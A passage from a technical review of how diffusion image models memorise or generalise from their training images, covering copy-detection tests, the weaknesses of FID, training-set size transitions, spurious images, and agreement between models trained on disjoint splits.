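It can also make the opposite error, because distorted images lie far from every real one and raise z. Pu and colleagues note that a z of zero or more can come from new shapes or bad ones, so they interpret the score only when comparing models with similar output quality on test prompts. A two-set comparison also needs a separate quality check, because pure noise is equally far from both sets and would pass.

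### Swapped splits and shared duplicates

Two random splits of equal size can differ slightly. One may happen to contain more typical faces, which lie closer to almost any generated face. Researchers can separate this effect from copying by training a second model on the control split.

For example, suppose the first model's outputs are on average 0.10 from split 1, its training set, and 0.12 from split 2. The second model trained on split 2, and its outputs are on average 0.11 from both. Split 1 is therefore nearer than split 2 by 0.02 for the first model and by 0 for the second. Any difference between the splits themselves affects both gaps equally. Copying brings each model's outputs nearer to its own training split, so if both models copy to the same degree, copying adds to the first gap and subtracts the same amount from the second. Half the sum of the two gaps, 0.01, is then due to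 the splits, and half their difference, also 0.01, is due to copying.

Stein and colleagues checked the fixed-reference test with another kind of swap. For 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10, they recomputed the score with half of the dataset's test images in place of the training set and the other half as the held-out images. The generators had not trained on either half, so the score should have changed a good deal if it mainly measured copying. It stayed almost the same for each model, and they concluded that it mostly reflects other properties of the outputs.

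Some CIFAR-10 test images duplicate training images, which weakens both designs of this check. In a two-set comparison, a generated copy may lie 0.02 from its original in the training set and 0.03 from a duplicate in the control split, so the two distances look balanced. In a fixed-reference test, duplicates make the held-out baseline too low. If 5% of the held-out images have an exact duplicate in the training set, a model could return exact copies 5% of the time and still match the held-out distances. Researchers can prevent this by looking for near-duplicates before splitting the data, then either keeping one image from each group or putting the whole group on the same side of the split.

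### Averages can hide a few copies

A comparison of typical distances can miss rare copies, even with clean splits of equal size. Suppose a model generates 10,000 images, of which 100 are copies and the rest behave exactly like new pictures from the source. In a two-set comparison, the share of generated images nearer to the training set rises from 50% to 50.5%, an increase of one standard error. In a fixed-reference test with 10,000 held-out images, Pr(B > A) falls from 0.5 to 0.495 and z is about −1.2. Neither change is large enough to distinguish from chance.

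Poor outputs can hide far more copies in the fixed-reference test. If a share c of the outputs are exact copies, and the others exceed a held-out distance with probability q, then

Pr(B > A) = (1 − c) · q

A model that copies 40% of the time therefore gets a perfect 1/2 if q is 5/6 for the rest of its outputs.

Meehan and colleagues anticipated this kind of cancellation. In one model of handwritten digits, they found z = −8.54 in one region of the data and +3.30 in another. Their full test therefore groups the training images into clusters, computes z within each, and averages the results, weighted by how many held-out images fall in each cluster. The number of held-out images limits how many clusters the test can use. With 50 held-out images for each ImageNet class, they could use only three clusters per class.

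Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that the fixed-reference test can miss copying even with clustering. Their training set was 2,000 points forming two noisy crescents in the plane. An artificial generator returned near-copies of just 20 of these points for a chosen share of its outputs, and the rest of its outputs were too widely scattered. Without clusters, the test missed the copying even when near-copies made up 40% of the output. With five or ten clusters, it detected copying at 40% but not at 30%, and with twenty clusters, at 30% but not at 20%.

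They propose looking at each training point separately. An output counts as a copy if it falls in a small ball around a training point and the model's outputs land in that ball far more often than points from the source would. In the experiment, the model had to land there at least 20 times as often, and the ball could hold at most 0.025% of the source's own points. For example, if the source would place one point in 10,000 in the ball and the model places one in 100, the outputs there count as copies. This method detected the copying at every rate tested, from 10% upwards, and flagged no copies for a perfect generator. It needs no control split, because it uses the number of training points in a larger ball to estimate how often the source would land in the small one. That estimate is much harder to make for images than for points in a plane.

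An average score can miss copying. On CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found exact copies among the outputs of most of the 13 generators, yet all 13 had fixed-reference scores between 43 and 70, well into the range that should indicate no copying.

Studies still rely on such averages. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.850 between generated images and their nearest ImageNet training images, using CLIP features, compared with 0.890 for held-out images. It concludes that its generator is "firmly in the non-memorizing regime". The figures show that the outputs as a whole are not unusually close to the training set. However, the average would also be 0.850 if 2% of the outputs were perfect copies with a similarity of 1 and the other 98% averaged 0.847.

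A researcher can also use the control split to count close matches instead of taking an average. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs lie within 0.05 of a training image, but only two lie within 0.05 of an image in an equally large control split. The source then produces about two close matches by chance, and the other 98 need another explanation. The control split provides a baseline that a fixed threshold alone lacks. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also works with individual images, counting copies per generated image and per training image.

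### Why FID does not reveal copying

Most papers on image generation report FID, so it would be convenient if FID also exposed copying. For generated images G and a reference set R of real images, the formula is

FID = ‖μ_G − μ_R‖² + Tr(Σ_G + Σ_R − 2(Σ_R^½ Σ_G Σ_R^½)^½)

Here μ_G and μ_R are the average features of the generated and real images, Σ_G and Σ_R describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Individual images affect FID only through these statistics. A model that returned its whole training set would match them exactly and have an FID of zero against that set. Jaziri and colleagues, who use small sets of faces as their references, treat FID as a secondary measure because reproducing those faces can improve it.

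Meehan and colleagues showed this insensitivity with a generator that picks a training point and adds a little noise. As they reduced the noise from the best-fitting amount almost to zero, the generator became a pure copier, but the Fréchet distance (the formula above applied directly to the points) hardly changed.

Another check, borrowed from tests for overfitting in supervised learning, compares FID against the training images with FID against test images, but it can miss copying. One might expect copying to make the first value lower than the second. Marion and Wu tracked both values while training a UNet with about 92 million parameters on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, using 5,120 test images as the second reference. As training continued, the model went from generating new images to generating near-copies, but the two FID curves remained nearly identical, falling, rising and falling again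 together. The sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the features along many separate directions, behaved the same way.

Marion and Wu explain this with the triangle inequality. Let W be a distance between two sets of images, such as the square root of FID. Then

|W(generated, training) − W(generated, test)| ≤ W(training, test)

If the training and test sets are 1 apart and the generated images are 10 from the training set, the generated images must be between 9 and 11 from the test set. However much the model copies, the difference between its images' distances to the two sets cannot exceed the distance between the sets themselves. That distance is small because both sets come from the same source, and copying does not change it. By contrast, the denoising loss did change in their experiment, with the loss on test images rising above the loss on training images as copying began.

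Marion and Wu's bound applies when the same outputs are compared with both the training set and the test set, so it does not conflict with an apparent counterexample from Pu and colleagues, who trained a model to generate three-dimensional objects from text. The model's Fréchet distance to the training set kept falling as copying increased, while its distance to the test set levelled off after about 200,000 steps. Pu and colleagues generated different objects for the two measurements, using training captions for the first and test captions for the second. Returning the original object for a training caption lowers only the first distance.

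## What happens to the generated images as the training set grows?

Wang and colleagues used the two-set comparison to study models trained on 300 to 30,000 images. On photographs of faces at 64 × 64 pixels, models trained on 1,000 images mostly copied them, while those trained on 3,000 showed no clear sign of copying. Good new images appear gradually, though. Studies that trained many models close to the transition found some outputs that recur from different seeds without matching any training image, and others that are new but less varied than real images.

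### Five training-set sizes

Wang and colleagues trained two models at each of five training-set sizes (300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 images), which took ten training runs per architecture for each dataset. The two models at each size were trained on splits with no images in common, and each split served as the control for the model trained on the other.

They trained UNets on human faces (FFHQ) and on churches and bedrooms (both from LSUN), each at 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels. They also trained UNets on animal faces (AFHQ), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 32 × 32. They trained DiTs on FFHQ at both resolutions, and on AFHQ and CIFAR at 32 × 32. The UNet has 128 feature channels in its first stage, and the DiT has six blocks.

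Every run lasted 50,000 steps with 256 images per step, for a total of 12.8 million image presentations. Each image in a small training set therefore appears far more often than each image in a large one, with fresh noise each time.

| Training-set size n | Presentations per image | Nearest-neighbour distances, FFHQ at 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 42,700 | Much smaller to the training split |
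| 1,000 | 12,800 | Much smaller to the training split |
| 3,000 | about 4,270 | Comparable |
| 10,000 | 1,280 | Comparable |
| 30,000 | about 427 | Comparable |

To obtain these distances, they generated 1,000 images per model from the same noise seeds, using 35 steps of the deterministic Heun sampler from Karras and colleagues. They measured distance as the mean squared difference between pixels.

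With 300 or 1,000 training images, the models largely reproduced those images. From 3,000 images, the two distances were comparable, and the paper reports no statistical difference between them above that size. The same change occurred with the other datasets and the DiTs, at training-set sizes that depended on the network's capacity and the image resolution.

These results locate the transition only roughly. No model was trained on between 1,000 and 3,000 images, so copying could have faded anywhere in that range. A low rate of copying could also have gone unnoticed. Even if 5% of 1,000 outputs were copies, the share of outputs nearer to the training split would rise by less than two standard errors. Because every model trained for the same number of steps, those with larger training sets repeated each image far fewer times.

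### Images that recur but match no training image

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) examined the transition in much finer steps in *Memorization to Generalization*. For each of four datasets, they trained 38 UNets on training sets ranging from two images to the whole dataset. Thirty of the 38 sizes were evenly spaced across the transition. These experimental details appear in a doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026).

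From each model they generated four times as many images as its training set contained, and sorted them using two distances:

- An image is memorised if its distance to the nearest training image is at most δₘ.
- It is spurious if it is not memorised, but its distance to the nearest other generated image is at most δₛ.
- It is generalised if neither condition holds.

A spurious image is one that the model generates from more than one seed but that is not in the training set. For example, a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, repeatedly produced a shirt with one sleeve. The training set has many shirts with two sleeves and many with none. A CIFAR-10 model repeatedly produced an aeroplane with a large wing that its closest training images lack. Both images look like distorted copies or like combinations of several training images.

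With few training images, nearly all outputs are memorised. As the training set grows, generalised outputs replace memorised ones, and the share of spurious outputs reaches a small peak while both kinds are present. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, this peak was 4%, at 5,862 training images.

That percentage depends on how many images the researchers generate, because a spurious image counts only if it appears at least twice. Suppose the model produces a certain new image from one seed in 50,000. At n = 5,862, the generated set has 23,448 images, and each occurrence of this image has about a 37% chance of having a match in the set. In a set twice as large, the chance is about 61%. Pham repeated the CIFAR-10 analysis with twice as many outputs, and the spurious share at the same n rose from 4% to about 6%. Even rarer recurring images would count as generalised in both analyses.

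The thresholds also affect the result. The researchers chose δₘ and δₛ by eye for each training-set size, looking for a dip between two peaks in the histograms of distances. They then checked borderline images and tightened a threshold if the categories looked too similar. In the Fashion-MNIST histograms of distances between generated images, the two peaks are hard to tell apart. For CIFAR-10 and LSUN churches, the thesis's main text gives FID as the distance, but its supplement gives LPIPS. They almost certainly used LPIPS, because it compares two individual images by their features in a trained network, while FID compares whole sets of images.

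Under these definitions, a poor copy of a training image can count as spurious. If a model produces the same distorted copy from many seeds, those outputs count as memorised when the distortion is smaller than δₘ and as spurious when it is larger. Two unrelated outputs can also fall within δₛ of each other because both are plain. An equally large sample of real images would show how often that happens by chance, but the method does not include this control.

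### Generation as memory recall

Pham and colleagues expected to find spurious images because of an analogy with associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and recover one of them from a damaged version. In the classic design, the Hopfield network, every possible state has a number called its energy, and the stored patterns lie at low points of the energy. Recall starts from the damaged pattern and moves to states of lower energy until it reaches a low point. The states from which recall reaches a given low point form its basin of attraction. If the network stores too many patterns, they interfere with one another, and new low points, called spurious states, can appear that match none of the stored patterns.

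A diffusion model has a similar energy. For a training set x₁, …, xₙ and noise level σ, Pham and colleagues define it as

E(x) = −2σ² · log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

Its gradient is 2(x − D(x)), where D is the empirical denoiser. The downhill direction therefore points from the noisy image x towards the denoiser's output, and a low point is an image that the denoiser leaves unchanged.

The example with training points at −1 and +1 shows how a blend can arise. There D(x) = tanh(x/σ²), so a low point must satisfy x = tanh(x/σ²). When the noise level σ is 1 or more, the only low point is x = 0, an equal blend of the two training points. When σ falls below 1, x = 0 becomes a peak between two new low points, which lie at about ±0.70 for σ = 0.9 and at about ±0.999 for σ = 0.5.

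For images, the noise must be even stronger. Two images merge into a single low point when σ is at least half the distance between them. The two 3,072-number images in the earlier example are 27.7 apart, so σ must be at least 13.9. Noise that strong hides the picture completely, and generation continues until σ is almost zero. The exact energy therefore has no such blends left by the time a picture emerges, so the spurious images must come from differences between the trained network and the empirical denoiser. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes a network that can learn the noised training set exactly, and that it does not obviously extend to real networks. They also do not claim that every spurious image is a mixture of training images.

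Pham and colleagues trained small networks on points from a circle to see the change from memorisation to generalisation directly. With two training points, the learned energy was lowest at those two points. With nine, it also had low points away from the training points. With 1,000, it was low all along the circle. For infinitely many training points and very little noise, the energy is approximately (R − 1)², where R is the distance from the centre of a circle of radius 1. This energy is equally low everywhere on the circle, so nothing draws different seeds to the same output. Pham and colleagues picture generalisation this way, and it would explain why generalised images do not recur.

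A further test on the image models supports the idea that spurious images have their own basins. The researchers added noise to a generated image, denoised it, and recorded the highest noise level at which the model still recovered it. The models recovered memorised images from the most noise, followed by spurious images, then generalised ones. Chance resemblance between two plain pictures would not by itself explain why a model recovers spurious images from more noise than generalised ones.

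The researchers report the result as the volume of a sphere, which greatly magnifies differences in radius. In 3,072 dimensions, a radius 10% larger gives a volume about 10¹²⁷ times as large. A second measurement, of how sharply the energy curves around each image, separated the three categories at many but not all training-set sizes. Pham notes that the results do not show that spurious states cause generalisation.

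### New images that still lack variety

A model that has stopped copying its training images may still generate images that don't match the distribution those images came from. For example, the faces that Wang and colleagues generated after training on 3,000 images were smooth and average-looking. To measure the mismatch, they split the variation among real faces into principal components. These are independent patterns of variation, ordered from those that differ most between images, such as broad areas of light and dark, to those that differ least, such as fine texture. For each component, they compared the variance of the generated faces with that of the real ones.

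The generated faces varied too little along the middle and lower components. This shortfall shrank as the training set grew and disappeared at about 30,000 images. Clear copying had ended by 3,000 images, but the models needed roughly ten times as many to match the variety of real faces by this measure. Matching the variance of every component is a weak test of fidelity, because images with badly formed eyes can pass it.

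Pan and Kern (2026), in *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, found a similar delay in UNets trained on between 64 and 32,768 maps of hydrogen gas from simulations of the universe. Fidelity is easier to check exactly for these maps than for photographs, because cosmologists know which statistics matter. One is the power spectrum, which describes how much the gas density varies at each spatial scale.

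With 64 training maps, the medium-sized UNet produced near-perfect copies. The cosine similarity between an output and its nearest training map was typically 0.9997, and the average power spectrum agreed well with that of the real maps. With 1,024 maps, the outputs were no longer copies, but their power spectrum was wrong at some scales and the densest pixels were missing. The agreement improved again from 4,096 maps onwards, so by these measures the outputs were least accurate just after the model stopped copying.

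A second set of models took two properties of a simulated universe as input, including its share of matter, and generated maps to match. Pan and Kern generated 64 maps for each of 32 universes that the models had not trained on, and used a separate network to estimate the share of matter from each map. For each universe, they checked whether the middle 68% of the estimates contained the requested value.

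| Source of the maps | Universes whose requested value lay in the 68% range |
|---|---|
| Real simulations | 27 of 32 |
| Model trained on 64 maps | 9 of 32 |
| Model trained on 1,024 maps | 15 of 32 |
| Model trained on 4,096 maps | 25 of 32 |
| Model trained on 32,768 maps | 24 of 32 |

The model trained on 64 maps gave nearly the same map for all 64 seeds, so the range of its estimates was about 2.5 times too narrow. With 1,024 maps, the estimates failed for a different reason. The generated maps were new but lacked about a third of the large-scale variation, and the estimates were too low for universes with a lot of matter. The generated faces had lacked variation mainly in the finer components. In both experiments, the images became new before they became faithful to the data, but different features came last.

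Pan and Kern's measure of novelty does not reveal this problem. It counts a generated map as novel if its similarity to the nearest training map is below a threshold, and reports the share of generated maps that pass. The threshold is set so that 95% of the training maps would pass when compared with the other training maps. If the training maps were independent, a perfect model would score about 0.95, because roughly 5% of new real maps would exceed the threshold. The medium-sized UNet scored 1 when trained on 1,024 maps. Its outputs may have been unusually different from real maps, which would fit their poor power spectrum. Or training maps cut from the same simulation may resemble each other, which would make the threshold too lenient.

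### Reported transition sizes

The table lists these results alongside Marion and Wu's experiments on CIFAR-10. For Pham's models, the range starts at the training set size where the memorised share begins to fall and ends where it levels off.

| Study | Images | UNet | Steps × batch size | Measure | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | FFHQ faces, 64 × 64 | 128 channels | 50,000 × 256 | Pixel distance to training and control splits | Between 1,000 and 3,000 |
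| Pham | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 8.9 million parameters | 500,000 × 128 | LPIPS thresholds | 500–8,000; spurious peak at 2,568 |
| Pham | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 35.7 million parameters | 500,000 × 128 | LPIPS thresholds | 2,000–16,000; spurious peak at 5,862 |
| Pham | LSUN churches, 64 × 64 | 27.4 million parameters | 800,000 × 64 | LPIPS thresholds | 1,000–8,000; spurious peak at 4,862 |
| Pham | LSUN churches, 64 × 64 | 109.7 million parameters | 800,000 × 64 | LPIPS thresholds | 4,000–16,000; spurious peak at 6,086 |
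| Pham | Fashion-MNIST, 28 × 28 | 24.5 million parameters | 400,000 × 128 | Pixel-distance thresholds | 4,000–16,000; spurious peak at 7,724 |
| Pham | MNIST digits, 28 × 28 | 24.5 million parameters | 400,000 × 128 | Pixel-distance thresholds | 4,000–32,000; spurious peak just below 21,379 |
| Pan and Kern | Hydrogen maps, 128 × 128 | Medium (up to 128 channels) | 200,000 × 32 | Similarity of principal components | 34% novel at 512; 100% at 1,024 |
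| Pan and Kern | Hydrogen maps, 128 × 128 | Large (up to 256 channels) | 200,000 × 32 | Similarity of principal components | 17% novel at 512; 84% at 1,024 |
| Marion and Wu | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | About 92 million parameters | Batches of 16, tracked throughout training | SSCD similarity above 0.6 | At 2,048, new images early in training and near-copies later |

The transition sizes range from about 500 to more than 20,000 images, so no single critical number fits them all. They vary partly because studies define the transition differently. In Pham's larger CIFAR-10 network, the memorised share levelled off only after n had increased eightfold. A study could reasonably report the value of n at the beginning, the end or the spurious peak as the transition size, and these values would differ by thousands of images.

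The type of image also matters. Pham used the same network, number of steps and batch size for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, yet the spurious peak for handwritten digits came at nearly three times the training set size. This is surprising because digits look simpler than clothes, though that simplicity may let a network store more of them. Digits also resemble one another closely, so a newly generated 1 may fall within the threshold of some training 1 without being a copy. A control split would help to separate these explanations.

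Larger networks made the transition at larger training-set sizes in both of Pham's comparisons. Quadrupling the number of parameters multiplied the training-set size at the spurious peak by 2.3 for CIFAR-10 but by only 1.25 for churches.

A training set of fixed size does not always give the same outcome either. At n = 2,048, Marion and Wu's model went from generating new images to generating near-copies simply because training continued. Pan and Kern note that their fixed number of training steps partly determines where the transition falls. The number of presentations per image at the spurious peaks also varies, from about 2,400 for MNIST to about 25,000 for the smaller CIFAR-10 network.

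There is no theoretical reason to expect generalisation to replace memorisation at the same training set size in every case. In the simplified models that Hunt and colleagues analyse, the boundary between the two depends on the number of training images, the type of image, the noise level and how much of the noisy image can be used to estimate each pixel.

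## Do models trained on different images learn to generate the same images?

A model can stop returning whole training images and still depend heavily on which images it was trained on. For example, it might combine the window from one photograph with the bed from another to make a new bedroom. A more demanding test is to train two models on sets with no images in common and start both from the same noise seed. If the output depends on particular training images, the two models should generate different pictures. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that two networks, each trained on a separate set of 100,000 faces, generated almost the same face from the same seed.

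### Why agreement is stronger evidence than distance

A distance test detects only outputs that lie close to a single training image by some chosen measure. It can miss shifted copies and patchworks of several training images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw such patchworks from networks trained on 100 bedroom photographs. Agreement between models with no shared training images rules out a much wider range of dependence on those images, because anything one model takes from its own images that the other model's images lack makes the outputs differ.

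Checking whether two denoisers agree is also more informative than comparing average denoising errors on training and test images, because two denoisers can have the same average error and still make different mistakes. If they return the same output for every noisy image, they have the same score function and so generate the same distribution of images.

However, two models can agree and both be wrong. Let D₁ and D₂ be denoisers trained on two independent training sets of size n, D̄ the average denoiser over all such training sets, and D* the best possible denoiser. The expected squared error of D₁ at a noisy image x splits into two parts:

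E‖D₁(x) − D*(x)‖² = ‖D̄(x) − D*(x)‖² + E‖D₁(x) − D̄(x)‖²

The first part is the squared bias, an error that the average over training sets does not remove. The second is the variance, which measures how much the denoiser changes from one training set to another. The expected disagreement between the two models is

E‖D₁(x) − D₂(x)‖² = 2 · E‖D₁(x) − D̄(x)‖²

This is twice the variance. D* does not appear in it, so even perfect agreement says nothing about the bias.

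Two models that always output the average of their training images, as in the earlier example, agree almost perfectly when their training sets are large, but each can generate only one blurred face. If V is the average squared distance of images from the true mean, the average squared distance between the two models' outputs is 2V/n, where n is the number of training images per model. With 100,000 images each, that is 0.002% of V.

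Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that attractive outputs do not guarantee low bias. They also show an upper bound on the error of the learned distribution, which depends on how far the denoiser falls short of D* at each noise level. Nobody knows D* for photographs, so they use artificial images for which theory gives the best possible result.

In one set, each picture showed a single disk. The pictures varied in only five ways: the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, the best possible denoiser removes all noise except along these five kinds of change. A UNet trained on 100,000 of these pictures also kept some noise in other directions, and it fell further short of the best possible result as the noise decreased.

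Another test used 100,000 faces whose pixels were all rearranged in the same random way. An ideal denoiser could undo the rearrangement, remove the noise and rearrange the pixels again, so the lowest possible error is the same as for ordinary faces. The network trained on the rearranged faces did substantially worse than one trained on ordinary faces. Its design suits images in which neighbouring pixels are related, and 100,000 examples did not make up for the mismatch.

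### From one face to 100,000

For their main experiments, Kadkhodaie and colleagues used celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. They trained a UNet with 7.6 million parameters on subsets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 faces. First they measured how well each network removed noise from its training images and from test images.

They report these errors as PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which is measured in decibels:

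PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(R² / mean squared error)

R is the range of possible pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, adding noise with σ = 0.1 gives a mean squared error of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 dB. A denoiser that cuts this error by a factor of ten raises the PSNR to 30 dB.

With 1 or 10 training faces, the networks denoised those faces well, and the output improved by one decibel for each decibel of improvement in the input. On test faces, the output was poor at every noise level. Memorisation explains this pattern. If the denoiser returns a training face whatever its input, its error on a test face is the distance between two different faces, which does not shrink as the noise decreases.

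As the training set grew, performance generally worsened on training images and improved on test images. At 1,000 faces, test performance had begun to improve at low noise levels. At 100,000 faces, training and test performance were practically identical at all noise levels.

They then trained pairs of networks on subsets with no faces in common. Before training, they removed images whose cosine similarity to another image exceeded 0.95. Otherwise, both subsets might have contained the same photograph, and if both networks had copied it, their matching outputs would have looked like generalisation.

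With up to 100 images, each network generated near-copies of images in its own subset, so the two outputs showed different people. At 1,000 images, the outputs still resembled faces in each network's subset but were distorted in places. At 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled their training images.

The number of times each image was shown during training probably does not explain this change. According to the paper, training lasted for 1,000 passes through the training set. If this applied at every set size, each face was shown equally often in large and small sets. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, images in larger sets were shown fewer times.

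Even with 100,000 training images, the two networks generated clearly different faces for some seeds. Kadkhodaie and colleagues traced one such pair through the sampling steps and found that the two images were heading towards the same face until about halfway, then separated. A small difference between denoisers can therefore have a large effect if it occurs before the face's identity is settled.

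### The noise that both models receive

The sampler in these face experiments added fresh noise at every step, and both networks received the same added noise and the same starting image. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, separated the effects of the added noise and the starting image. They generated images with the published networks trained on 100,000 faces, in 100 trials of 250 steps each.

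The average cosine similarity between two samples was 0.91 when they shared the added noise and 0.02 when they did not. With the same added noise, using different starting images instead of the same one lowered the similarity only from 0.93 to 0.89. The starting image probably has little effect because each step removes part of what remains of it and adds identical noise to both samples, which makes them more alike.

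The effect of the added noise also depends on its timing. Emmerling and colleagues replaced one fifth of the noise sequence at a time and found that replacing the first or last fifth changed the final face less than replacing one of the middle fifths.

The agreement does not depend on noise added during sampling, though. Kadkhodaie and colleagues repeated the experiment with a deterministic sampler, a convolutional network of a different design and two subsets of 20,000 bedroom images at 32 × 32 pixels. The paired outputs were again nearly identical, and much closer to each other than to any training image.

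Emmerling and colleagues also trained two UNets on only 500 butterfly photographs each, with no overlap between the two sets. Given the same added noise, the networks generated similar butterflies. Other studies found that models copied from training sets this small, but the short training here, only 50 passes through the photographs, may explain the difference. Marion and Wu's model generated new images early in training and near-copies later. The butterfly networks may have agreed because neither had yet learned much beyond what all the photographs had in common. Their outputs would then have low variance but high bias.

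### Different networks trained on the same images

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. Most were UNets and one was a transformer. They also differed in their training method, including how they added noise, and in their deterministic sampler.

Both models in each pair generated images from the same 10,000 seeds. For every pair of models, at least 70% of the resulting image pairs had an SSCD similarity above 0.6. SSCD can be unreliable on small CIFAR-10 images, but a simpler measure gave a similar result. For the least similar pair of models, 68% of the image pairs differed by an average of less than 15 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

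All seven models had the same training set, so their agreement alone cannot show that they generalised. Two models that approach the empirical denoiser will return the same training image from the same seed. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by comparing trained networks with the empirical denoiser, and found that with small training sets the networks' outputs closely matched the denoiser's.

Models with the same training set therefore agreed closely both when they copied training images and when they generated new ones. Models with disjoint training sets agreed only when they generated new images, so comparing them is far more informative about generalisation. The comparison of architectures shows instead that the agreement is not peculiar to one UNet.

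Zhang and colleagues also trained one diffusion model on images generated by another. When the two models were given the same seeds, 80% of the paired outputs were above the similarity threshold. The second model had learned nearly the same mapping from seeds to images, even though it was trained without the first model's seeds.

Other types of generator usually lack this property. In generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), a network f converts a random vector z directly into an image. Wang and colleagues point out that rotating all the vectors z leaves their distribution unchanged. A network that rotates z before applying f therefore generates the same distribution of images, but assigns the images to different vectors. Training does not favour either assignment. In a diffusion model, the data distribution determines the score, and the score determines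 which image each seed produces under deterministic sampling.

Models can agree less on a task they were not trained for. When Zhang and colleagues used trained models to fill in missing parts of pictures, UNets still agreed with each other, as did transformers, but UNets and transformers agreed much less with one another. One explanation they suggest is that the partly filled images are unlike the noisy images from training, so the training data no longer determine what the denoiser should do.

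### The mean and covariance that random splits share

If the data determine the score, two models should learn the same score when their training sets contain the same relevant information. Wang and colleagues identify two simple statistics that make up part of this information, the average image and the covariance, which describes how pixel values vary together. They generated images from networks trained on two separate splits of 30,000 faces and found that the images resembled those of a linear denoiser, which uses only these two statistics.

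Let μ be the mean of the images, Σ their covariance matrix and I the identity matrix. The best linear denoiser is

D(x) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ)

This formula treats each principal component of the images separately. Along a component with variance λ, the denoiser multiplies the noisy image's deviation from the mean by λ/(λ + σ²). It therefore keeps almost all of the deviation when λ is much larger than σ², and removes most of it as noise when λ is much smaller.

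With this denoiser, the whole deterministic sampling process has an exact solution. If sampling starts at noise level σ_T, then along each component

output deviation = √(λ / (λ + σ_T²)) · seed deviation

Suppose σ_T is 80, far above the variation in the images, and the seed lies 80 (one standard deviation of the noise) above the mean along some component. The output then lies about √λ (one standard deviation of the images) above the mean along that component. The seed thus determines how many standard deviations the output lies from the average image along each component. Two training sets with the same mean and covariance give exactly the same output from the same seed.

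Random splits come close to this. For Gaussian data, the typical relative error of a variance estimated from n images is √(2/n), which is about 4.5% for 1,000 images and 0.8% for 30,000. The linear denoisers from the two splits gave almost identical outputs.

Although real networks are nonlinear, their denoisers are often close to the linear formula at high noise. Sampling settles the broad arrangement of light and dark at these noise levels, so two networks can share that arrangement even if they later treat edges and textures differently. The networks' images became more similar to the linear outputs as the training set grew. At 64 × 64 pixels, however, the linear outputs looked worse than the networks' images, especially around edges, because a mean and covariance do not describe edges well.

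### How a small training set distorts the denoiser

Estimating one variance is easy, but the covariance matrix of a 32 × 32 colour image has about 4.7 million distinct entries. With a small training set, their errors have a systematic effect. Wang and colleagues calculate it with random matrix theory, which describes the average behaviour of large matrices estimated from random data. Averaged over possible training sets, the learned linear denoiser at noise variance σ² behaves like the ideal linear denoiser at a larger noise variance κ. The value of κ satisfies

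κ − σ² = γκ · tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹]

Here γ = d/n is the number of values in each image divided by the number of training images, and tr is the normalised trace, the average of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The equation is easy to solve if every component has variance 1, so that Σ = I. The trace is then 1/(1 + κ), and the equation becomes

κ² + (1 − σ² − γ)κ − σ² = 0

The denoiser keeps a fraction 1/(1 + κ) of the signal (the deviation from the mean). For images with 3,072 values and σ² = 0.1, the positive solution gives these results.

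| γ | Number of training images | κ | Share of the signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | about 1,000 | 2.24 | 31% |
| 0.1 | about 30,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 0 | unlimited | 0.10 | 91% |

With about 1,000 images, the denoiser behaves as if the noise variance were more than 20 times its true value. It loses so much because 1,000 images can vary in at most 1,000 independent directions, about a third of the 3,072 available. The training set has no variation in the other directions, so the denoiser removes anything there as noise.

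Fine detail needs more data because the variances in real photographs are very unequal. The learned denoiser keeps a share λ/(λ + κ) along each component. Suppose the true noise variance σ² is 0.01 and a small training set raises κ to 0.05. Along a broad component with λ = 10, the share kept falls only from 99.9% to 99.5%. Along a fine-detail component with λ = 0.05, it falls from 83% to 50%. Sampling also determines fine detail at low noise, where κ exceeds σ² by the largest factor. Losing detail pulls the output towards the average image, which is consistent with the smooth faces that networks trained on 3,000 images generated.

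The theory also predicts where two linear denoisers will disagree. Along a component with variance λ, the variance of the denoiser's output across training sets is proportional to

λ / (λ + κ)²

This is largest when λ = κ, because a component with much more variance than κ is easy to estimate, and the denoiser removes most of a component with much less. The denoisers therefore disagree about broad features of the face at high noise and about fine features at low noise.

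In the final images, disagreement along broad components starts to fall at small training-set sizes, while disagreement along fine components falls only at larger ones. The trained networks showed part of this pattern. As n grew, their disagreement fell most along the broad components, but it stayed the same or increased along middle and fine components. Over-smoothing probably explains the increase, because two models that both leave out skin texture cannot differ in it, but they can once they begin to generate it.

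Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained UNets on images from 20 × 20 to 160 × 160 pixels and compared how well the networks denoised training and test images. Larger images needed a larger training set to bring the difference in PSNR below a given threshold, but the step from 80 × 80 to 160 × 160 required far fewer additional images than the step from 40 × 40 to 80 × 80. The researchers' explanation is that the coarse content of an image makes its fine details easier to learn. A linear denoiser cannot benefit from this because it processes each principal component separately. The larger images also had larger networks, with up to 31 million parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution.

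### Splits with different statistics

If shared statistics cause the agreement, training on splits with different statistics should reduce it. Wang and colleagues tested this by ranking 32 × 32 faces by their position along the second principal component. They made training sets of 3,000 faces from the bottom, middle and top of this ranking. A fourth set took half its faces from each end, which increased the variance along the component without shifting the average. Two random splits served as controls.

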